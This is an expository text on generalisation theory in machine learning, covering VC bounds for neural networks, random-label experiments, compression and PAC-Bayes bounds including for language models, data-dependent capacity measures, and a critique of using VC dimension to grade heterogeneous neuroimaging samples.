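If a source supplies a share w of the data, the error on that source can be as high as the average error divided by w, up to 100%. For example, an average error of 5% can mean 50% error on a source that supplies a tenth of the data, or 100% error on one that supplies a twentieth.

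The permitted gap leaves even more room for errors to concentrate in one school. If a line errs on 5% of 5,000 students, the VC inequality allows an average error of up to 24%, which could include a 100% error on a school with a tenth of the students. Applying the inequality to that school's 500 students alone requires knowing which students they are, and gives a permitted gap of 0.54.

An average error of 5% also does not imply that the schools differ, because a rule that is wrong about 5% of the students at each school has the same average.

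## Neural networks with more capacity than data

The VC inequality gives a useful bound only when the sample is much larger than the VC dimension, but a neural network's VC dimension is often larger than the sample. A neural network has simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to later layers. With two classes, the sign of the final output is the label. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which changes them in small steps to reduce the error on the training sample. The hypothesis class is the set of all classifiers that the network can produce with different weights.

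### The VC dimension of a network

A neural network with W weights whose units output only 0 or 1 has a VC dimension at most of order W log W. Cover proved this in 1968, Baum and Haussler proved it again in 1989, and Maass showed in 1994 that some networks reach this bound.

Most modern networks use units with piecewise-linear functions instead, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the larger of its input and zero. For these, Goldberg and Jerrum had an upper bound of order W² in 1995. Three years later, Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir lowered it to WL log W + WL² and found networks with a VC dimension of order WL. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, closed most of the remaining gap. The largest VC dimension of such a network lies between

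c × WL log(W/L) and C × WL log W,

where c and C are constants.

The upper bound comes from counting regions in the space of all weights, as in Cover's theorem. Each data point divides this space into regions according to which units it switches on. Within a region, the input to a unit is a polynomial in the weights of its own layer and all earlier ones, and the polynomial's zeros divide the region further. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of regions by at most a power of the sample size whose exponent is the number of weights up to and including that layer. Over L layers, the exponents add up to at most WL. If units output only 0 or 1, the outputs of earlier layers are constant within a region, so each layer contributes only its own weights and the exponents add up to W.

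The lower bound comes from storing labels in the digits of weights, as the sine class does. In one of Bartlett and colleagues' constructions, the inputs can be 100,000 pairs (i, j), with i from 1 to 10,000 and j from 1 to 10. For each i, one weight stores the labels of its ten pairs as binary digits. The first layer selects the weight for i, and the remaining layers extract its digits, five at a time, and output the jth digit. The network has 13 layers and 11,090 weights, and it shatters all 100,000 points.

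Suppose we train this network on 50,000 examples. The VC inequality depends on the growth function at twice the sample size, where its value is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the resulting upper bound on the gap is 3.3. Researchers call this bound vacuous because the gap can never exceed 1. Even if the VC dimension were exactly 100,000, the general formula would require about 860 million examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

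### Networks that fit random labels

The 100,000 points in this construction are contrived, so a network might still be unable to fit arbitrary labels on real data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. They trained networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million weights, once on the true labels and once on random labels. They also tried ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

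| Data and network | True labels: training error | True labels: test error | Random labels: training error | Random labels: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, three plain layers of 512 units | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 0.5% | 40.2% | 4.8% | 99.9% |

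With random labels, the test errors match those of blind guessing, which are 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights can fit any labels on any m distinct points in n dimensions. They first project the points onto a line along which no two coincide. They then give each point a unit that outputs zero until just before that point and rises afterwards. Working from left to right, they can set each unit's output weight to produce the right value at its point, because all later units are zero there. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, this construction uses 102,352 weights.

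The experiment does not contradict the VC inequality. A bound for the whole class must hold for every distribution, including one with random labels, so for the Inception network and 50,000 images it must permit a gap of about 90 percentage points. It permits the same gap for the true labels, so it cannot explain why the actual gap there is only 14 points. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the theory guarantees a small gap if the class has low capacity, and that these classes don't meet that condition. The gap can still be small without the guarantee.

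The part of the class that training can reach is also large, because the same training procedure found the networks that fit random labels. The usual restraints on training do not explain the result either, since the errors in the table are for networks trained without them. Adding random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the Inception network's test error on true labels only from 14.3% to 11.0%.

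### Counting only the classifiers that training reaches

Training might still reach only a small set of classifiers when the labels are real. Researchers tried to describe this set by how large the weights are or how far they move during training, and derived bounds from those quantities. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested two such bounds on five-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. As the sample size m grew, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68 because the weights moved further with more data.

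They then proved that in some cases no refinement of this kind can work, even for a linear classifier. In their example, each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, so this part determines the label. The second part is noise: D independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. The weights start at zero, and a single training step adds y times the input for every training pair. The first part of any input then contributes 4 towards the correct label. The contribution of the noise depends on the input:

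- For a new input, the noise contributes a random amount around zero. If D = 1,024m, its standard deviation is about 1, so it outweighs the 4 only about once in 30,000 cases.
- For a training input, the weights contain a copy of the input's own noise, which adds about 32 towards the correct label. The empirical error is zero.
- If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, that copy contributes −32 instead. The total is about −28, so the classifier gets every point wrong.

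The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. A uniform-convergence bound with confidence 1 − δ may fail on a set of samples with total probability δ, but the set must be the same for all classifiers. If δ is at most 1/4, these samples and their reversals have total probability at most 1/2, so the bound must hold on both some sample and its reversal. The classifier trained on the first has a generalisation error near 0 but an empirical error of 1 on the second, so the bound has to permit a gap of nearly 1. This holds even if the class contains only trained classifiers with negligible generalisation error.

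Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although it did well on random test points.

This does not conflict with the theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence, because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, the theorem does not imply that uniform convergence can explain a particular algorithm's success on a particular distribution.

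The large gap in the example is also in the harmless direction, since the empirical error exceeds the generalisation error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but say that it does apply to existing techniques, including those that look one-sided. A one-sided bound holds trivially for their restricted class, because if every classifier in it has a generalisation error of at most ε, that error cannot exceed the empirical error by more than ε. However, this argument assumes the low generalisation error that a bound is meant to explain. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for training with weight decay.

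Two replies kept uniform convergence but applied it differently. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) compares the trained predictor with a surrogate for which uniform convergence does hold, and separately bounds the differences between the two. For linear regression with more features than examples, the surrogate is the predictor that the same method would have learned from labels without noise. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) considers only predictors with small weights that fit the sample perfectly. Requiring a perfect fit would exclude the pairing of the classifier with the reversed sample in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, because the classifier gets every point of that sample wrong. Zhou and colleagues showed that this version can explain why one method of linear regression succeeds on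 noisy data, which the ordinary version cannot.

Both replies concern simple models. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) still calls it unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks.

### Bounds for compressible networks

Another approach gives each classifier its own bound. As in structural risk minimisation, we divide the permitted probability of failure δ before seeing the data, but among single classifiers h instead of classes. If their shares P(h) add up to at most 1, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give

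generalisation error ≤ empirical error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

for all h at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. If a code fixed in advance describes h in b bits, we can set P(h) to 2^(−b). The permitted gap then depends on how far we can compress the trained network, however large the class is.

The Inception network has 1.65 million weights. At 32 bits each, they give a permitted gap of about 19 for 50,000 images. Reducing the permitted gap to 0.1 at 95% confidence would require compressing the network to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. Describing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so the permitted gap exceeds 1 for a network that fits them. Unlike a VC bound, this bound can therefore be smaller for real labels than for random ones.

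PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single networks to probability distributions over networks. This can shorten the description, because it no longer has to specify every weight exactly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that bounds the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with 95% confidence. For ImageNet, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports a 2022 bound of 40.9%, but notes that good bounds of this kind require compressing the network.

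For language models, the bounds apply to the loss in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as independent examples. Because models have far more weights than training documents, getting a non-vacuous bound this way required compressing the models so severely that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens instead and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

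Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, refined the token-based approach and tested it on models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. In a typical case, they put the training loss at about 2 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. The bound allows the loss on new tokens to be about 1.8 nats higher, or 3.8 in total, which is equivalent to choosing among about 45 tokens, compared with 50,000 for random guessing. They found that the bound tightens as models grow, if the training data grow in proportion. But the bound applies to a compressed and slightly smoothed version of the model, and it covers new draws of each token after the same preceding text, not new documents.

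*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a generalization bound from the number of features active inside a model instead of from its weights. For Gemma-2B, which has about two billion weights, the bound is 13.6 bits per token, compared with 18.0 for random guessing. A loss of 13.6 bits is still equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 12,000 tokens.

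Wilson concludes from such bounds that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because the mathematics behind the bounds is decades old. A polynomial of degree 150 with stronger penalties on its higher powers also behaves this way, fitting pure noise perfectly but learning simple patterns from structured data. On Wilson's account, a large class does no harm if training favours simple classifiers among those that fit.

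Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the bounds but not the explanation. A compression bound is tight only if some classifier that fits the data has a short description in a code chosen beforehand, and no theorem guarantees that real data will suit a particular code. Wilson answers that, empirically, both trained networks and real-world data tend to have short descriptions. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about the data, and the VC inequality does not need such an assumption. A compression bound can therefore certify a particular network after training, but why training finds compressible networks remains open.

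### A perfect fit to a mixed sample

If schools A and B have pass marks of 50 and 70, as before, no classifier that uses only the grade can get below 10% error on an equal mix of their students. But if 1,000 students all have different grades, Zhang and colleagues' construction fits the students' pass or fail results perfectly with 2,001 weights. It would also fit perfectly if all the students came from A, or if a clerk had entered some of the results wrongly.

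Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on CIFAR-10 images after replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones. The networks fitted the training set perfectly however many labels were random. Zero training error is therefore no evidence that a sample is uniform or correctly labelled.

The test error rose with the share of random labels, but a high test error can have other causes. The plain network in the table misclassifies 47.6% of test images without any added label noise. Training also slowed down as the share grew, but its speed depends on the images too, since networks began to fit images of pure noise sooner than real images with random labels. A perfect fit rules out only the possibility that two identical inputs in the sample have different labels.

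## Capacity measured on the sample itself

The VC dimension is a property of a hypothesis class, so it is the same for every sample. Half-plane classifiers, which divide the plane with a line, always have VC dimension 3. But if 600 students are plotted by their grades in two subjects, these classifiers can label them in hundreds of thousands of ways when the points are scattered over the plane, and in only two ways when all the students have the same pair of grades. Several other capacity measures depend on the observed points.

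### Counting the labellings of the observed points

The simplest such measure is N(S), the number of labellings that the class can produce on the sample S. The growth function G(m) is the largest value of N(S) over all sets of m points. Since the sample is random, N(S) is random too, and Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, summarises it in three ways:

- the VC entropy, which is the expected value of ln N(S);
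- the annealed entropy, which is the logarithm of the expected value of N(S);
- the logarithm of the largest possible value, ln G(m).

The VC entropy is never larger than the annealed entropy, which is never larger than ln G(m). For example, suppose two students' grades are independent and each is equally likely to be 40 or 60. Half-space classifiers on the grade alone can produce two labellings if the grades are equal and four if they differ. The VC entropy is then (ln 2 + ln 4)/2 = 1.04, the annealed entropy is ln 3 = 1.10, and ln G(2) is ln 4 = 1.39.

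By Vapnik's theorem, uniform convergence holds for a given distribution P exactly when the VC entropy divided by the sample size m goes to zero as m grows. If the annealed entropy divided by m goes to zero, the probability of a large gap also shrinks exponentially fast. Uniform convergence holds for every P exactly when ln G(m)/m goes to zero, that is, when the VC dimension is finite.

A class of infinite VC dimension can therefore be harmless for some distributions. One example is the class described earlier, which can pick out any finite set of points on the line where a student's two grades are equal. If the grades have a joint density, the class almost always produces only one labelling of a sample, so its VC entropy is zero.

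The VC inequality also holds if G(2m) is replaced by the expected number of labellings of 2m points, because its proof fixes those points before counting labellings. But calculating that expectation requires knowing the distribution P. *On the Effective VC Dimension* (Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik, 1994) avoids this by considering only random divisions of a given dataset into training and test halves. All the points are then known, so a bound on the difference in error between the halves can use the number of labellings of those points.

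### The best fit to random labels

N(S) counts the labellings that a class fits perfectly and ignores how closely it fits the others. Empirical Rademacher complexity, named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher, takes near misses into account. Give each of the m points a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the classifier h that agrees best with these signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average agreement over all random signs:

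R(S) = E[ max over h of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₘh(xₘ))/m ].

A classifier's agreement is 1 if it matches every sign and 0 if it matches half. R(S) is therefore 1 minus twice the lowest error rate the class can reach on random labels, averaged over all labelings. It is 0 if the class has only one classifier and 1 if the class shatters the sample.

For the corners of a regular hexagon, we can work out R(S) exactly. Lines fit 32 of the 64 labellings perfectly. The best line makes one mistake on another 30 labellings, and two mistakes on the two that alternate around the hexagon. The average is 34/64 mistakes on six points, or an error rate of 8.9%, so R(S) is 0.82.

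With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

generalisation error ≤ empirical error + R(S) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2m).

The proof has three main steps:

1. Consider the largest amount by which any classifier's generalisation error exceeds its empirical error. Replacing one student changes this amount by at most 1/m, so it is unlikely to be far from its average over samples.
2. To bound that average, compare the sample with a ghost sample and swap pairs at random, as in the proof of the VC inequality. The average is at most twice the best agreement between random signs and the classifiers' errors.
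3. A classifier's error on a pair (x, y) is (1 − y h(x))/2. The 1 averages out, and the factor of 1/2 cancels the factor of two from step 2. Multiplying a random sign by the fixed label y gives another random sign, so y drops out too. What remains is the average of R(S) over samples, and R(S) is itself unlikely to be far from its average.

The last step explains why the observed labels have no effect on R(S), although the bound is about errors on those labels.

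R(S) cannot exceed √(2 ln N(S)/m). The Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture-08* derives this from Massart's lemma, which limits the average of the largest of N random sums. A single labelling's agreement with random signs is usually close to zero, and choosing the best of N labellings raises it only in proportion to √(ln N). Replacing N(S) with its maximum G(m) gives the main term of the bound that Sutherland derives by averaging over random signs.

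Researchers can estimate R(S) by assigning labels by coin toss, training a classifier on them, and recording its error. Zhang and colleagues did much the same when they trained networks on random labels. A network that fits random labels of two classes perfectly has an R(S) of about 1, so the bound is uninformative for it. If training misses the best fit, the estimate is too low. This can easily happen even with half-spaces, because finding the one with the fewest errors is computationally hard in high dimensions.

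### 600 points in six places

Suppose that 600 students have only six different pairs of grades, with 100 students at each pair, and that the six pairs are in general position in the plane. The 600 students then count as six points, so half-planes can produce 32 labellings. Now move each student's point by an arbitrarily small amount, so that all 600 are in general position. By Cover's theorem, half-planes can now produce

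2 × (1 + 599 + 179,101) = 359,402

labellings. The largest subset that half-planes can shatter has three points in both cases. Vayatis, in *The Role of Critical Sets in Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theory*, calls the size of this subset the empirical VC dimension. It is the same before and after the movement, although the number of labellings has grown more than 11,000-fold.

If we replace R(S) with √(2 ln N(S)/m) in the error bound, this growth raises the permitted gap at 95% confidence from 0.27 before the movement to 0.37 after it.

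Before the movement, R(S) is at most 0.08. Even a class that could label the six places in all 64 ways could do no better than follow the majority of the random signs at each place, and with 100 signs the majority usually leads by a small margin. After the movement, a line can also split a group of 100 students. R(S) cannot fall, because all 32 earlier labellings are still available, and it can rise to at most 0.21.

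The students still come from the same schools. The six pairs of grades might have come from six schools or from a single school that rounds its grades heavily, and the small change in the grades might only reflect a decision to record more decimal places. N(S) measures coincidences among the inputs. It increased because inputs that used to coincide no longer do, and it would have increased by the same amount however many schools there were.

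### Margins and the scale of the data

Moving a point by a millionth of a grade point can change N(S) greatly because a line may pass arbitrarily close to the points it separates. Margin-based measures require some distance between the hyperplane and the points. Vapnik considers hyperplanes that label only points at least a distance Δ, the margin, away from them. If all the points lie in a ball of radius R in n dimensions, the VC dimension of these hyperplanes is at most 1 plus the smaller of n and R²/Δ². With 100 measurements, a radius of 1 and a margin of 0.25, the bound is 17, compared with 101 without a margin. This result helped motivate support vector machines, which choose the separating hyperplane with the largest margin.

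The fat-shattering dimension extends this idea to classes of real-valued functions, where the sign of the output gives the label. A class shatters the points x₁, …, xₖ with margin γ if there are reference values r₁, …, rₖ such that, for every labelling, some f in the class has f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ wherever the label of xᵢ is +1 and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ wherever it is −1. The fat-shattering dimension at γ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters with margin γ.

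For the functions w·x, where the vector of weights w has length at most Λ and the inputs have length at most R, the fat-shattering dimension is at most (ΛR/γ)². The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the class shatters k points with margin γ. For every labelling y₁, …, yₖ, some w satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ − rᵢ) ≥ γ at every point.
2. Adding these inequalities shows that w·(y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ) is at least kγ + y₁r₁ + … + yₖrₖ. The left-hand side is at most Λ times the length of y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ.
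3. Average over all labellings. The terms with rᵢ cancel. The average length of the sum is at most R√k, because steps in random directions largely cancel one another. So kγ ≤ ΛR√k, which means that k is at most (ΛR/γ)².

The number of dimensions does not appear in this bound. The same argument about random signs shows that the empirical Rademacher complexity of these functions, with w·x in place of h(x), is at most ΛR/√m.

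If we fix γ before seeing the data, the corresponding error bound is

generalisation error ≤ share of training points with y f(x) < γ + (2/γ) R(S) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2m),

again with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 points, Λ = R = 1 and γ = 0.25, the last two terms add up to at most 0.12 at 95% confidence, in any number of dimensions. The price is that the first term counts correctly classified points as errors if they are too close to the boundary. This term depends on the observed labels, although R(S) does not. A researcher who wants to choose γ after looking at the data has to divide the permitted probability of failure among several values beforehand, as in structural risk minimisation.

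Measures with a fixed bound Λ on the weights change little when the points move slightly. If every point moves by at most η, each value w·x changes by at most Λη, and so does R(S). For the 600 students, with Λ = 1, a movement of 0.001 changes this version of R(S) by at most 0.001, while N(S) rises from 32 to 359,402.

These measures do depend on units. If a school multiplies all grades by ten, half-planes can still produce the same labellings, but R(S) for functions with bounded weights becomes ten times as large. A change of units in part of a pooled file can therefore affect the measure, but so can a wider spread of grades within one school.

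### Measuring the VC dimension by experiment

For many classes, nobody can calculate the VC dimension. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, proposed estimating it from the behaviour of a training method. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw 2n labelled examples and divide them into two halves.
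2. Reverse all the labels in one half, and train a classifier on all 2n examples.
3. Restore the labels, and record the difference between the classifier's error rates on the two halves.
4. Repeat this many times and average the differences. Then do the same for other values of n.
5. Find the number h for which a theoretical curve best fits these averages. This h is the estimate of the VC dimension.

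If the labels in one half of the sample are reversed, a classifier has low training error when it is right on the unchanged half and wrong about the true labels of the other half. Minimizing training error therefore means finding the classifier with the largest difference between its true-label error rates on the two halves. A more flexible class can achieve a larger difference.

The curve depends only on the ratio τ = n/h. It equals 1 when τ is below 0.5, and otherwise

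0.16 × (ln(2τ) + 1)/(τ − 0.149) × (1 + √(1 + 1.2(τ − 0.149)/(ln(2τ) + 1))).

The curve's formula combines two theoretical upper bounds, one for small τ and one for large τ. Vapnik and colleagues found the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically, and chose 0.149 so that the curve equals 1 at τ = 0.5. The curve falls to 0.72 at τ = 1, 0.29 at τ = 5 and 0.19 at τ = 10. For example, if the average difference is 0.29 with 200 examples in each half, τ is 5 and the estimate is 200/5 = 40.

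Vapnik and colleagues tested the method on several types of linear classifiers. According to McDonald and colleagues, the method recovered the known VC dimension, one more than the number of features, however the data were generated. They add that it can fail if the data are too regular or not independent.

The result depends on the inputs because the experiment nearly measures a Rademacher complexity. The difference between the error rates equals the classifier's average agreement with the 2n training labels, half of which are reversed. If the original labels are coin tosses, the training labels are random signs, and the average difference is exactly the Rademacher complexity on 2n points, provided training finds the best fit.

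Convex polygons show how far the estimate can then be from the VC dimension. Suppose 600 students sit at the corners of a hexagon, 100 at each, and coin tosses decide their results. A polygon can match the majority training label at every corner, which gives an average difference of 0.08. With n = 300, this corresponds to a τ of about 50 and an estimate of about 6. The VC dimension of convex polygons is infinite, but the experiment can only detect that they shatter six places. The labels also affect the estimate slightly. If all the students at each corner had the same result, it would be about 5.

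Later work mostly criticised the method's reliability. Shao, Cherkassky and Li (2000), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design*, found that random variation made accurate estimates difficult, and that better choices of sample sizes and numbers of repetitions improved them. Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, attribute the method's limited use to its instability, which they think arose because the theoretical curve was too loose a bound. McDonald and colleagues, by contrast, treat the bound as tight. The fitting step requires a tight bound, because an upper bound that is too high would make the estimate of h too low.

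McDonald and colleagues also pointed out that an error bound cannot simply use an estimate in place of the true VC dimension. They offered a theorem that limits the probability of an estimation error larger than δ to

13 exp(−r c δ²/36,864),

where r is the total number of training runs and c measures how strongly the curve responds to changes in h. An error bound can then use the estimate plus δ, with an allowance for the probability that the estimate is further off. But the theorem needs an enormous number of runs. If we know only that the VC dimension is at most 100, c is at most 1/10,000, because the curve stays between 0 and 1. For an estimation error of 10, the formula then falls below 1 only after about 9.5 million training runs.

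The proof is also in dispute. Mpoudeu (2017), in *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection*, says that one step does not follow and that the theorem is not true as stated, but expects some version of it to hold. In the later paper, Mpoudeu and Clarke nevertheless credit McDonald and colleagues with proving that the estimate converges to the true value. Mpoudeu also questions the derivation of the curve because it conditions on an event whose probability goes to zero.

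Vayatis objected that such estimates needed confidence intervals, and supplied them for a simple class. Each classifier in the class labels the numbers from 0 to x as +1, where x is below some limit q, and the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The VC dimension is 1 for every q. Vayatis estimated an effective dimension from how fast the probability of a large gap falls as the sample grows, and got 1.00 ± 0.22 for q = 1 but 0.57 ± 0.04 for q = 0.1. Vayatis also defines the effective dimension as the VC entropy divided by ln 2, which would give a different number, about 6.7 for q = 1 and 100 points.

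### What each measure depends on

The table compares the measures for half-spaces and linear functions. "Scale" refers to multiplying all inputs by the same number.

| Measure | Observed inputs | Observed labels | Scale | Source of each point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | no | no | no | no |
| Number of labellings N(S) | yes | no | no | no |
| VC entropy | only their distribution | no | no | no |
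| Rademacher complexity R(S), half-spaces | yes | no | no | no |
| Rademacher complexity R(S), bounded weights | yes | no | yes | no |
| Fat-shattering dimension, bounded weights | only the range allowed for inputs | no | yes | no |
| Margin of a trained classifier | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Estimate by the 1994 experiment, half-spaces | yes | slightly | no, if training finds the best fit | no |

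For a given set of grades, N(S) and R(S) would be the same whether or not schools A and B had the same pass mark. The margin of a trained classifier could change, since different pass marks would change some of the labels. But none of the calculations uses the column for each student's school, so shuffling that column would leave every value in the table unchanged.

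## Grading heterogeneous samples by linear separability: two neuroimaging studies

Gorriz and colleagues, in an appendix to their paper on cross-validation, proposed using the VC dimension to assess how heterogeneous a sample is, although capacity measures ignore which source each point came from. They reasoned that a line can separate a few clusters however we assign them to two classes, but that with more clusters it fails for many assignments. In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) later varied the number of clusters and their arrangement separately, and found that the arrangement matters far more.

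### Why small mixed samples are a problem

Neuroimaging researchers often train a classifier to tell two groups apart, such as patients and healthy volunteers. If its accuracy under K-fold cross-validation is clearly above 50%, they conclude that the groups differ. With few participants, the result depends heavily on how the data are divided into folds. Gorriz and colleagues argue that mixed samples make this worse, because the folds can contain the clusters in different proportions.

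The usual safeguard is a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses many times, repeats the cross-validation each time, and checks how often the shuffled data give an accuracy as high as the real data. Gorriz and colleagues argue that this test still produces too many false positives when samples are small and mixed. They designed a stricter test and needed simulated samples of varying heterogeneity to try it on.

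### Six clusters in the plane

Their simulated samples consist of several bell-shaped clusters, half of them in each class. If the clusters are compact and far apart, we can treat each one as a point at its centre and ask whether a half-space classifier separates the two classes of centres.

There are 20 ways to assign six clusters in the plane to two classes of three, or 10 if swapping the class names doesn't count as a change. Gorriz and colleagues report that a line can separate the classes in three of these 10 groupings but not in the other seven. They treat the seven as the realistic cases, because real diagnostic groups also tend to overlap and have several modes. They also claim, much more generally, that any data-dependent capacity measure detects whether a sample is likely to come from a distribution with several modes.

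The VC dimension has a limited role in this procedure. Gorriz and colleagues use its value for lines in the plane, which is 3, to sort layouts they designed. They do not calculate a VC dimension from brain scans, and if they did, the result would depend only on the number of features.

### Recounting the groupings

By Cover's theorem, lines in the plane can produce 32 of the 64 labellings of six points in general position. The appendix derives its counts from the statement that linear classifiers in n dimensions can produce only 2^(n+1) labellings of the clusters, which would give 8 for six clusters in the plane. That is the number of labellings of three points. A hexagon also shows that 8 is too low, because a line can cut off any one of its six corners and the corner can get either label, which already makes 12 labellings.

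The appendix also gives a formula, (h choose h/2), for the number of separable labellings with equally many clusters in each class, where h is the VC dimension. When h = 3, h/2 is 1.5, so the ordinary binomial coefficient is undefined. Extending binomial coefficients to fractions gives about 3.4, but the correct number for a hexagon is 6, two labellings for each separable grouping.

Another slip is in the proof by Gorriz and colleagues that half-spaces have VC dimension n+1. The proof assumes that half-spaces shatter every set of n+1 points in general position. But the paper uses the linear definition of general position, which allows three points in the plane to lie on one line, and half-spaces cannot shatter those points. The value n+1 is still correct.

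The figure of three separable groupings in ten holds only for some layouts. The number of such groupings is a known quantity in geometry. In *Halving Lines and Their Underlying Graphs*, Khovanova and Yang (2012) define a halving line of an even number of points in general position as a line through two of the points that leaves the same number of the other points on each side. They show that each way of dividing the points into equal halves with a line corresponds to exactly one halving line. To find that line, we turn the dividing line anticlockwise as far as it can go without changing the two halves, until it touches two points.

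The number of separable groupings with three clusters per class is therefore the number of halving lines of the six centres. Khovanova and Yang give a minimum of three, which occurs when the centres form a convex hexagon, and a maximum of six. They also prove that every number in between occurs. The table shows how many groupings a line can separate in each of three layouts, by the number of clusters on each side.

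| Layout of the six centres | 1 against 5 | 2 against 4 | 3 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular hexagon | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Regular pentagon and its centre | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Small triangle inside a large one, same centre, corners pointing the same way | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Each row adds up to 15. Adding the case where all six clusters are in one class gives 16 groupings, or 32 labellings, as Cover's theorem requires. The theorem determines this total but not the number of equal splits. The VC dimension, which is 3 for all three layouts, determines even less. A line therefore fails on four to seven of the ten equal splits, depending on where the centres lie.

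The same happens with four clusters, which can be divided equally between two classes in three ways. A line can separate the classes in two of these groupings if the centres form a convex quadrilateral, and in all three if one centre lies inside the triangle formed by the others. In the triangle case, a line fails only when the inner cluster is alone in its class, which never occurs in the simulations because they use only equal groupings.

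Part of the argument holds for every layout, because the share of equal groupings that a line can separate becomes small as the number of clusters grows. According to the counts that Khovanova and Yang cite, a line can separate at most 9 of the 35 equal groupings of eight clusters, and at most 13 of the 126 groupings of ten. A linear classifier would therefore probably fail if someone assigned many clusters to two classes at random. But diagnosis is not a random assignment of clusters. Several subtypes of a disease may all differ from healthy brains in the same direction, and a line can then separate patients from volunteers however many subtypes there are.

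### The CUBV test

The stricter test, K-fold Cross Upper Bounding Validation (CUBV), adds a worst-case allowance to the cross-validated error and accepts a difference between the groups only if the total is at most 0.5. If two equally large groups do not differ, every classifier has a generalisation error of 0.5, the same as guessing, so an upper bound below 0.5 must be wrong. A bound that fails with probability at most η therefore gives a false positive with probability at most η.

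The approach grew out of two earlier papers. In *Statistical Agnostic Mapping*, Gorriz corrected the accuracy of classifiers in 116 brain regions for the possible gap between training error and true error. The VC bound was more pessimistic than a bound derived from Cover's count. With one feature, 417 scans and 95% confidence, the VC bound allows a gap of about 0.21, and the Cover bound allows about 0.08. However, the two bounds cover different classes of classifier, because only the VC bound allows an offset. *A Connection Between the Pattern Classification Problem and the General Linear Model* (Gorriz and Suckling, 2020) then added a worst-case allowance to the training error inside a permutation test.

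CUBV takes its allowance from a PAC-Bayes bound. Let R be the cross-validated error, m the sample size and D a penalty for the classifier's weights, which equals half the squared length of the weight vector if no weights are dropped at random. For a number λ above 1/2, the upper bound is

R + (1/(2λ − 1)) × (R + (2λ²/m) × (D + ln(1/η))),

and the test uses the λ that makes it smallest. Solving for that λ gives a simpler form of the rule: CUBV accepts a difference when the cross-validated accuracy exceeds 50% by at least

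√((D + ln(1/η))/m).

For example, if the weight vector has length 2, so that D = 2, and η is 5%, the classifier would need 100% accuracy with 20 participants, 72% with 100, and 60% with 500. The rule includes neither the VC dimension nor the number of clusters, so clusters can affect the result only by changing the accuracy or the weights.

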